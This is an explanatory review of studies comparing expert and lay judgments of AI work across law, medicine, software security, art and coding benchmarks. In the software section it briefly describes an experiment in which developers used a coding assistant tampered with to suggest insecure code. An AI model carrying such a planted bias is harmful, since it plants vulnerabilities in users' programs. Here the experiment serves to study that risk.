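A bigger limitation is that the professors had little time to answer. They were asked to spend about three minutes on each answer, do no research, and imagine a long line of students waiting. In Hannover, physicians and pharmacists typically spent between 30 minutes and two hours on a reply, which a senior physician then checked. The law study is a fair test of what students get after class, but it doesn't show that professors would prefer AI to a colleague's careful work. The judging was also quick, at about 45 seconds per comparison in trial runs, so the judges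 could have missed subtle errors.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with one another more than the minimum that the AI's win rate would allow. That benchmark is lenient. If the AI had a 75% chance of winning every pair, two professors choosing independently would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The professors actually agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, a kappa of roughly 0.39, but only about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and questions of doctrine, a kappa of less than 0.1. This calculation is rough, because the AI's chances surely varied from pair to pair, but it suggests that on many questions the professors shared little beyond a leaning towards the AI, much like the general readers of fiction.

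Professors whose own answers did well with their colleagues were about as likely to choose the AI's answers as the other professors were, so the data don't support the idea that only mediocre teachers are impressed by AI. The sample may be unusual in other ways, since only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and they seem to have co-written the paper. Julian Nyarko, who led the research, cautions in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that the team is not calling for wholesale adoption of AI tutors. The professors judged the answers, but nobody measured whether students learned more from them.

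The two legal studies don't show that experts and laypeople both prefer AI lawyers, because the two groups judged different kinds of answers in different ways. The laypeople judged advice on British law by GPT-4o, one answer at a time, and said how confident they would feel acting on it. The professors judged explanations of American law by a newer model, side by side, and chose one for a student. No group rated both sets of answers, and half a point on a nine-point scale can't be compared with a 75% win rate, so the studies also don't show which group favoured AI more.

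### Other professions and counselling

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark introduced in 2025, extends blind comparison by experts to 44 occupations. Experienced professionals contributed tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, each with a finished human version. Others in the same occupation then compare that version with an AI's without knowing which is which. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These figures include ties, unlike the win rate in the law study.

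Presentation influenced the professionals who rated work in GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead overall and did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Professionals can reasonably count good design as part of a slide deck's quality, but their overall preference doesn't show whether the figures on the slides were right.

Studies of AI counselling mostly lack expert ratings to compare with those of laypeople. Hatch and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA Meets Therapists*, had 830 people read replies by therapists and ChatGPT to descriptions of couples in therapy. The participants could barely tell which were which, and they rated ChatGPT's replies higher on qualities that therapists consider important. No therapists rated the replies, so the study can't show whether a professional would have noticed a reply that sounded caring but would have made things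 worse.

### Do experts come round to AI as models improve?

GDPval suggests that they do, because its tasks stay much the same while the models change. The professors' verdict also suggests this, though it covers only models from 2025. Salinas and colleagues ranked newer models too, with Claude Opus 4.7 coming first, but they used another AI model, Llama-4 Maverick, as the judge. Llama-4 Maverick had matched the professors' majority verdicts on the earlier answers about as well as the most typical professor did. It is unknown whether it would still match them on better answers.

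The gap between experts and laypeople is harder to track over time because no study has shown the same two groups answers from successive models. In the studies of bowel disease, doctors and patients disagreed about the accuracy of GPT-3.5, whereas specialists rated GPT-4o's answers as accurate as those of gastroenterologists and patients were about equally satisfied with both. This could equally reflect convergence or differences in the questions, doctors and raters. The two groups of raters in the cancer study also disagreed completely about the empathy of GPT-4, although both groups in the German study liked that model.

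As models make fewer errors, expert and lay ratings would converge somewhat even if laypeople never got better at spotting mistakes. If experts catch every error and laypeople catch half, a model that gets 40 answers in 100 wrong will produce 20 that laypeople approve and experts reject. If it gets only 4 wrong, they will disagree on 2, and the two groups' overall ratings will look almost the same. Laypeople would still miss half the errors, or perhaps more if the remaining ones are subtle.

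## Tests in which the right answer is known

A mole is either cancerous or harmless, and a biopsy can usually show which. Tests whose answers can be checked independently like this give the strongest evidence about who catches errors, because differences in taste can't explain why one group does worse than another.

People may believe a wrong answer because they don't notice the error or because the answer persuades them to give up a correct belief. Suppose a chatbot describes tazobactam as a sedative. A patient who has never heard of the drug may accept this because nothing about it looks odd. A doctor who knows the drug may read a confident explanation and begin to doubt what they knew. Researchers can measure whether people notice errors by showing them wrong answers and asking them to judge whether each is correct. To measure persuasion, they also need to know what people thought before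 they saw the AI's answer.

### Poor medical answers that laypeople accepted

Shekar and colleagues tested whether laypeople notice errors. GPT-3 answered 150 medical questions, and four physicians graded 56% of the answers as accurate and 44% as poor. About 300 people took part in the study's three experiments, but only 96 of them rated the quality of answers blind, each scoring ten answers from 1 to 5.

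| Average rating | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Poor AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The poor AI answers scored slightly higher than the doctors' on every question, though only the difference in ease of understanding was statistically significant. The doctors' answers and the AI's did not differ on a standard readability formula, but some of the doctors' answers read like hasty notes, with typing errors and missing words.

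These laypeople could distinguish accurate AI answers from poor ones, but only slightly. They accepted accurate answers as valid 95% of the time and poor ones 87% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. They also had a strong bias towards accepting answers (c is about −1.4 if accurate answers are the target). A developer who trained a model on their approval would barely penalize the poor answers.

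The doctors' answers were not a reliable standard of accuracy, which makes the comparison with them less alarming. Other physicians who graded all the answers without knowing their sources found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' and GPT-3's. The AI's marks in the answer key may also have been too low. Three of the four physicians who made the key later graded the doctors' answers too, and they knew which answers came from the AI, so bias may partly explain their lower marks for it.

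Laypeople probably notice blatant errors more often than subtle ones. In the study by Denecke and Gabarron, most people didn't accept the inaccurate advice, but some of GPT-3's answers were much less obviously wrong. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that it might, but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. A layperson would struggle to see anything wrong with GPT-3's cautious reply.

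Shekar and colleagues can't show how much better experts would have done, since the physicians supplied the answer key. The study of mistakes in Chinese radiology reports compared experts and laypeople directly by having both check the same material. Radiologists caught about twice as many mistakes as non-physicians, which is stronger evidence that training helps people notice errors.

### Explanations for right and wrong diagnoses

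*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) measured how much an image-recognition model persuaded people without medical training. The researchers taught 623 participants the usual warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. Each participant then classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole with the model's help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. About half the participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the model's, and could then change their minds.

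Participants saw the model's diagnosis in one of four forms. Some saw only the diagnosis and a confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model's diagnosis, a set of similar photographs, or a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an older model that can read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the first model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the reasons. This nearly isolates the effect of fluency, because only the presentation of the diagnosis changed.

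The table shows how much the participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's diagnosis.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead researcher's department, gives the figures for written explanations as "about 13%" and "about 21%". Arithmetic shows that these are percentage points rather than relative changes. With ten right diagnoses and two wrong ones, the average change is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the overall gain.

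Most of the harm from wrong AI advice came from the diagnosis itself. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its diagnosis and a confidence level lost 14.6 points, and people who saw a written explanation lost 6.5 more. The evidence for this extra harm is only moderate. For wrong diagnoses alone, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with a written explanation (p = 0.035).

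People also had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poor written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs did. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, but someone who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign would find it hard to reject this explanation.

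Deferring to the AI still helped on average, because the AI was right 83% of the time. If written explanations raise accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI is right and lower it by 21.1 when it is wrong, they improve accuracy overall as long as the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. This assumes that people would trust a worse AI just as much. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from people mistaking fewer harmless moles for cancer. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11 points, while accuracy on melanomas barely changed. So the AI would have spared people some needless worry but wouldn't have helped them find more cancers.

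### Did expertise protect the primary care physicians?

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph of a skin condition, without a short list to choose from. The conditions included eczema, Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma. The physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI's help and about 33% of the time with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

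The researchers conclude that expertise protects physicians from bad advice. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas non-experts may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weak evidence for it. They were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, which is less than the laypeople lost even without an explanation.

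The AI was right about 79% of the time, so the physicians would have done far better by copying it. Still, their three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time, up from 16% without help. They seem to have often added the AI's suggestion below their own first choice, which is a sensible way to treat advice from an unfamiliar source.

A fairer comparison is with the 320 medical students who did the same task. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if the only cases they got right were ones that the AI also got right. After statistical adjustments, the proportion of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). This supports the idea that experience helps, but the measure doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from not knowing the answer. With a baseline accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who ignored the AI entirely would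 still miss all of the two or three cases that the AI got wrong, and so count as deferential, roughly three times in four.

Written explanations may also affect physicians differently from laypeople. Physicians improved least with written explanations (17.7 points) and most with a diagnosis without an explanation (25.8 points). The pattern among laypeople was the reverse, as we would expect if fluent writing mainly sways people who lack the relevant skill. However, the difference among physicians could be due to chance.

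Physicians may be more likely to resist an AI's suggestion if they form their own opinion first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred noticeably more when they saw the AI's suggestion before making a diagnosis. With written explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. However, the adjusted difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.15), and final accuracy was about the same in either order. Asking people to commit to an answer first is an easy precaution, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that it works.

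### Skin specialists who gave up right answers

Expertise seems to protect physicians less from being misled by AI when more of their initial answers are right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

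The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The clearest test of persuasion is the 48 cases in which a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of these cases, or 35%.

The laypeople who read written explanations in Xu and colleagues' experiment did about as well as the specialists. Their accuracy fell by 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong, a loss of about 30% of their right answers if they started out as accurate on those photographs as on the others. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but these results don't suggest that specialists are much harder to persuade. All of the specialists had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so committing first wasn't enough to keep them from being misled.

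Whether the specialists kept their own right answer depended strongly on the citations. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. A convincing citation may persuade an expert in the way that fluent prose persuades a layperson.

However, Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign the citations to be convincing or unconvincing. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the sources more generously, in which case the citations didn't cause the change of mind. The numbers are also small. A better test would show physicians the same wrong answer, some with a relevant-looking citation and some without.

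The specialists got more cases wrong by distrusting CORA than by trusting it too much. In 61 cases, they started with a wrong answer, saw the right one from CORA and still ended up wrong, while wrong advice made them abandon a right answer in 17 cases. The study's counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the cases, so the specialists would have scored higher if they had copied its answers. When an AI is more accurate than an expert, the expert's disagreement is more often a mistake than a correction. Disagreement can still be valuable if the expert catches the most dangerous errors, but the study didn't measure how harmful each error would have been.

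### Security flaws in code

Software security can also be judged without relying on opinion, because an attacker can either exploit a flaw or not. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to build part of a website where people could register, log in and save links. One group worked without AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working programs for five common weaknesses.

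| Weakness | Programs affected, no AI | Programs affected, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure storage of passwords | 40% | 19% |
| Visitors can slip commands into the database | 21% | 10.5% |
| Visitors can slip code into web pages | 79% | 75.5% |
| Poor checking of what visitors type | 83% | 84% |
| No check that users meant to send a request | 96% | 94.5% |

On average, programs avoided 1.8 of the five weaknesses without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.077 across the three groups). Gemini may have helped with passwords and databases, but almost every program in every group lacked protection against unintended requests. A missing protection may be harder to notice than a faulty line because there is nothing on the screen to look at.

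Developers with more years of programming wrote somewhat safer code, but the correlation was only 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. The study found no significant overall effect of security experience, although the researchers set a low bar by counting anyone who had taken a security course as experienced. Without AI, developers with and without security experience both averaged 1.8. With paid Gemini, those without security experience averaged 2.7 and those with it only 2.0, but the groups were small.

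One possible explanation is that people who knew little about security accepted more of Gemini's advice, much of which was good. One participant trusted the code because they didn't know enough to tell whether it was insecure, and would have accepted bad code just as readily. Several experienced developers said they checked Gemini's suggestions against their own knowledge, but Jost and colleagues couldn't see how they used Gemini.

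The study therefore measures neither failure directly. The security of a finished program depends on what the developer asked for, what Gemini suggested and which flaws the developer caught. Experienced programmers may write safer code with or without AI, and the analysis didn't test whether experience mattered more when people used Gemini. The study can't measure persuasion because nobody recorded what the developers planned to write before they saw the AI's suggestions.

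Earlier experiments that Jost and colleagues review also had conflicting results, though they used models that are now long out of date. Perry's team found that 47 students and professionals wrote less secure code with an AI assistant, and that those with security experience were less likely to trust and copy its output. Sandoval's team found at most a small increase in security bugs among 58 students. Asare's team found, in a study of 25 people, that an assistant led to more secure code on the harder task and made no difference on the easier one.

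In the experiment closest to a test with planted errors, Oh and colleagues studied 30 professional developers, some of whom used an assistant that had been tampered with to suggest insecure code. Those who used it were more likely to write insecure programs. Professional experience therefore didn't reliably protect them, but without a group of beginners we can't tell whether it helped at all.

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, lists developers' expertise among the main influences on the quality of AI-assisted code. Even highly skilled developers won't catch flaws in code they don't read, however, and the review cites an industry report that fewer than half of developers consistently check AI-written code, although 96% don't fully trust it.

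Researchers could better test whether programmers notice flaws by giving experienced and inexperienced programmers the same AI-written code, with known flaws to find, much as project maintainers review a proposed change. To measure persuasion as well, researchers could then show the programmers who found a flaw an AI's defence of the code and count how many changed their minds.

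## Experiments in which judges are told who made the work

An expert who rates an AI's work lower than a layperson does may have found more faults in it, or may just dislike AI. Researchers try to rule out dislike in blind comparisons by hiding the source. To measure it, they run label experiments, in which they show people the same work and randomly label it as made by a human or an AI. Any difference in ratings beyond chance must then come from the label.

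In *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023), 149 people rated 30 AI-generated paintings. Each painting had a "human-created" or "AI-created" label, chosen at random for each person. People gave paintings higher ratings for liking, beauty, profundity and worth when the label credited a human.

When judges rate work labelled as human above work labelled as AI, the AI label may have lowered ratings or the human label may have raised them. A group that sees no label is needed to tell which. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), average liking was 2.87 for music labelled as AI, 2.89 for music without a label and 3.15 for music labelled as a film soundtrack. The soundtrack label seems to have increased liking, while the AI label did not measurably reduce it.

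### Stories and pictures

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran the largest set of experiments, 16 studies of creative writing conducted between March 2023 and June 2024 and reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, about 27,000 people took part, and telling them that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, enough to turn a 5.0 into about a 4.7. The researchers tried to shrink the penalty by changing the story's perspective, giving the AI a name and a personality, and presenting the work as a collaboration between a person and an AI, but none of this reliably helped. Prizewinning stories by human writers also received lower ratings when the label credited AI.

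Other experiments found no penalty. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how creative, enjoyable or original people considered short stories. The labels did change how much effort people thought a story had taken. People guessed that a story with a human label had taken about 148 minutes to create, far longer than one with an AI label. These results don't contradict the average penalty of 6%, which a single experiment could easily miss, but they do suggest that an AI label rarely lowers people's opinion of a story by much.

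*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a moderate negative effect on judgments about a work's meaning (26 studies) and a small one on emotional response and liking (27 studies). The results varied a lot between studies, even after de Rooij accounted for the audience's age and the style of the art. In an interview for Dolan's *Bias against AI art is so deep* (2026), de Rooij said that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which may provoke a stronger reaction than presenting it as a tool used the way artists really use it.

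In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people which of two passages better fitted a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and the other was GPT-4's attempt at the same style. Some people saw no authorship labels, some saw true ones and some saw the labels reversed. Thirteen language models did the same task.

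| Labels | People chose the AI passage | Models chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

In Haverals and Martin's experiment, reversing the labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and LLMs' choices by 34.3, so replacing human judges with LLMs wouldn't remove the bias. The label for human-written text also named Queneau, so some of the effect on people may come from respect for a famous author. Haverals and Martin found a similar bias when they retested the LLMs with neutral labels, but they didn't retest people.

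People may rely less on labels when they can check the work. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke that rule nine times. When GPT-4's version was labeled correctly, 12 of 31 people chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it was credited to a human. The models chose it more often when it was credited to a human, 64% of the time compared with 29%. About 30 people per group is thin evidence, and other experiments suggest that people don't always hold on to a checkable rule like this.

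### Legal and medical documents

In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024), 75 lawyers and law students rated two short documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt. People had written both, but each participant saw one with an AI label and the other with a human label. The average correctness rating was 4.69 out of 5 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. Thirty-five participants rated the human-labelled document as more correct, 7 favoured the AI-labelled one and 33 scored them equally.

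The count of 35 to 7 needs some unpacking, because one document was more detailed and did better overall (34 participants rated it as more correct, and only 9 favoured the brief one). When the detailed document had the human label, it won 26 to 0. When the labels were the other way round, the human-labelled document won only 9 to 7. Comparing each document with itself is fairer. The human label was worth 0.43 points to the detailed document and 0.5 to the brief one. Both documents met the requirements of Czech law, so the label changed lawyers' and students' ratings of correctness when the legal content was the same. (Participants scored "the AI-generated document" and "the human-crafted document" in the same survey, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers were comparing.)

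*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also tested judgments of accuracy, in an experiment with a representative sample of UK adults. Participants judged online content to be less accurate when it carried an AI label.

The label matters in medicine too, though much less than the answer itself. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues found that clinicians considered ChatGPT's replies to patients on an online forum more empathetic than physicians' replies. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, showed replies to 65 of the same questions to 1,454 people recruited online. Each person read one reply, was told truly or falsely that a physician or a chatbot had written it, and rated it from 1 to 5.

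| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Quality | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Physician | 3.65 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 3.10 | 2.76 |

Crediting a reply to a physician raised its empathy rating by about 0.3 points. But replies the chatbot actually wrote scored about one point higher than the physicians' replies, and they still scored well above them when credited to the chatbot.

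The size of the label's effect is uncertain. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed attention checks or couldn't say who the stated author was. Of those left, 978 had read that a physician wrote the reply and 476 that a chatbot did. If the groups started out equal in size, the researchers dropped about 60% of the chatbot group and 20% of the physician group, so the people who remained may differ in more than the label they saw.

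### Does expertise change the effect?

Some evidence suggests that experts react more strongly than laypeople to being told who made a work. Gu and Li (2022), in *Who made the paintings*, showed the same human-made paintings to 143 people with art training and 156 without. Those with training gave the paintings an average of 70.5 out of 100 when the label credited famous artists and 59.8 when it credited an AI. The untrained group's ratings barely changed. The difference between the groups is only just significant (p = 0.049), and the trained group may have been responding partly to the word "famous" rather than to whether the artist was human.

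Radiologists showed a similar pattern in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), in which 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine read chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Only the radiologists rated the AI-labelled advice significantly lower. However, the label's effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (p is about 0.16, calculated from the published standard errors), so the study doesn't establish that radiologists reacted differently from the other physicians. The label also made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so the radiologists seem to have used the AI-labelled advice despite rating it lower.

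In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the team repeated the experiment using only correct advice, and the radiologists' bias did not reappear. The radiologists were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when the advice carried an AI label. In the legal study, the more experienced group seemed less affected by the label, though that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22).

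| Study | More expert group | Points lost with AI label | Less expert group | Points lost with AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and Li | Art-trained | 10.7 (of 100) | Untrained | 1.9 |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | Radiologists | 0.53 | Other physicians | 0.22 |
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Radiologists | −0.02 | Other physicians | 0.04 |
| Harasta and colleagues | Lawyers | 0.31 (of 5) | Law students | 0.62 |

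Only Gu and Li compared experts with laypeople. The other comparisons are between people with more and less training in the same profession.

Research on music is no more conclusive. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of listeners and concluded that the evidence doesn't establish whether expertise strengthens or weakens the bias. In one of those studies, 120 people liked identical piano recordings less when they thought an AI was playing, and musical expertise had no clear effect on this bias. Other samples are too small to settle the question. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork*, for example, included only 23 music experts and didn't test whether expertise affected the bias.

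The studies above probably had too few experts to show whether an AI label affects experts and laypeople differently. Suppose the label lowers laypeople's ratings by 0.3 standard deviations and experts' ratings by 0.6. If each person rates one work with one label, an experiment needs roughly 350 people in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those effects. Two of the groups are experts, so it needs about 700 experts, and none of the studies had more than a couple of hundred. Having everyone rate several works reduces the number needed, but probably not by enough.

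It's unclear whether experts are more biased than laypeople, but experts' training clearly doesn't make them immune. Knowing about AI may not help either. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), who judged faulty arguments, reported a lot of experience with AI, but the labels still influenced them.

### Recognizing AI without a label

When experts know that an AI made something, their ratings reflect both the quality of the work and their attitude to AI. Gu and Li's results suggest that a painting art-trained judges rate 60 out of 100 under an AI label might have scored about 71 under an artist's name. Researchers can help separate the two influences by collecting a blind rating first, then revealing the source and asking again. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites an experiment that did this with images, and ratings fell after the reveal.

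Leaving off the label doesn't fully solve the problem, because experts may recognize AI work by its style. The physicians in Hannover picked out nearly all of the chatbot's answers, so they might as well have had labels. For less perceptive judges, some of the bias remains. Suppose that believing a human made a work adds L points to its rating, and that a judge correctly identifies a share a of both the human and the AI works. The human works then get the bonus a of the time and the AI works get it 1 − a of the time, so the human works gain an unearned advantage of

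(2a − 1) × L

A judge who guesses at random (a = 0.5) gives neither human nor AI works an advantage, and one who is always right gives human works the full L. Professional artists identified about 75% of pictures correctly in the large test described earlier, and crowdworkers about 59%. Combining those figures with the label effects in Gu and Li gives human pictures an advantage of about 5 points out of 100 among artists and less than half a point among laypeople. The two groups would then appear to disagree about quality even if they saw the same merits in every picture. These advantages are probably overestimates, since a hunch is likely to sway people less than a label does.

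It's hard to tell from ordinary data how often people dislike a work because they recognize it as AI-made. *Beauty Is Human* reports that people who love an AI picture tend to think a human made it, but they may have guessed "human" because they loved it. People who recognize AI work don't always dislike it. In an experiment described in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, people could tell AI paintings from human ones and still preferred the AI's. Some experts can't recognize AI work. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026), 71 listeners with musical training guessed who had composed short melodies, and their guesses had very little to do with who actually wrote them.

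The writers from MFA programmes rejected prompted AI prose but preferred the fine-tuned model's, probably only partly because they could recognize the prompted prose as AI-written. The AI's win rate among them rose by about 31 percentage points after fine-tuning. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, the AI's share was only 7.5 points higher without labels than with true ones. Even if the writers had recognized every prompted passage and none of the fine-tuned ones, recognition could explain the whole rise only if they were about four times as sensitive to the source as those participants.

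### When the source should count

Calling all of this bias assumes that the source shouldn't matter, which is debatable in art. Bellaiche and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred works labelled as originals to identical works labelled as forgeries, a preference few would call a mistake. If people value a painting partly because someone had something to express and worked to express it, learning that nobody did is a good reason to value it less. An art teacher who marks down an AI painting for this reason may be applying a standard rather than showing bias, but a developer who only wants to know how the picture looks would be better served by a blind rating.

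This defence doesn't cover everything the label changes. Based on six studies, De Rooij also found a small effect on judgments of basic visual features such as colour and brightness, which don't depend on who made the work.

In medicine, the source of an answer can be evidence of its accuracy, but the same answer is equally accurate whoever wrote it. A patient who can't check a drug dose may reasonably trust a physician more than a chatbot with a poor record, while a pharmacologist who has looked up the dose doesn't need to know who wrote it. Empathy is a harder case, because some patients want to know that a person cared about them, in addition to reading kind words. For them, the 0.3 points that replies gained when they were attributed to a physician may reflect something they value.

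## Judgments of AI output in everyday use

People also judge AI work outside experiments, because they want to use it. A programmer who accepts AI-written code has to work with it afterwards, and someone who clicks a thumbs-up in a chatbot is rating an answer to their own question. These judgments come from real users in huge numbers, sometimes with a lot at stake. But the records often don't show who the judges are, and they can't show how people would have judged work they never saw. For example, someone who gives up on a chatbot after a bad answer leaves no more ratings.

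### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it, but each project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the official version. Maintainers are unusually expert judges because they know both the programming language and the particular project. AI developers have mostly relied on automated tests rather than maintainers' judgment. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model a real problem from an open-source project and runs tests to see whether the model's change fixes it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, in which maintainers often found that changes from high-scoring models were not good enough.

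In a March 2026 study by METR, four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. Nobody told them which changes came from an AI. They said whether they would merge each one and, if not, why.

Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated that figure as the best score anyone could expect and divided the models' results by it. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its corrected rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. After this correction, the models' approval rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with about 35 points without it. Even with the correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that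 passed the tests.

The correction is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected rate in the example between 42% and 62%. The maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the correction is too small. Individual reviewers also affect the gap, which was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where one maintainer did all the reviewing.

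Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the program or didn't fix the problem. In those cases the maintainers were judging correctness, and they caught errors the tests had missed. Objecting to wordy code is closer to a preference, though messy code does slow down the next programmer. The mix of problems varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was noticeably weaker.

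This study compares expert maintainers' judgments with test results and includes no laypeople. Someone who can't read code can still run the program and see whether it works, so laypeople's judgments might be closer to the test results than to the maintainers' judgments.

The results also don't show that AI agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The newest models in the study date from 2025. The reviews were hypothetical, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally run.

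### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into a benchmark called FrontierCode. For the original version, released in June 2026, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote a rubric for each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed any one of them. Such a change scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

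One task was to add a function to handle every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines the old way. A user running the program would have seen nothing wrong, because the text on the screen was exactly the same. This was a blocker under the rubric, because if a programmer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line would go there.

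Software runs the tests and an LLM judge applies the criteria for things like readability, so the maintainers don't review each model's work themselves. The experts' judgment enters mainly through the rubric, so the rubric's quality is very important. Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and then try to write a valid one that the rubric would wrongly fail.

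A harder version followed in October. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the new version has larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs even when the instructions mention only one place.

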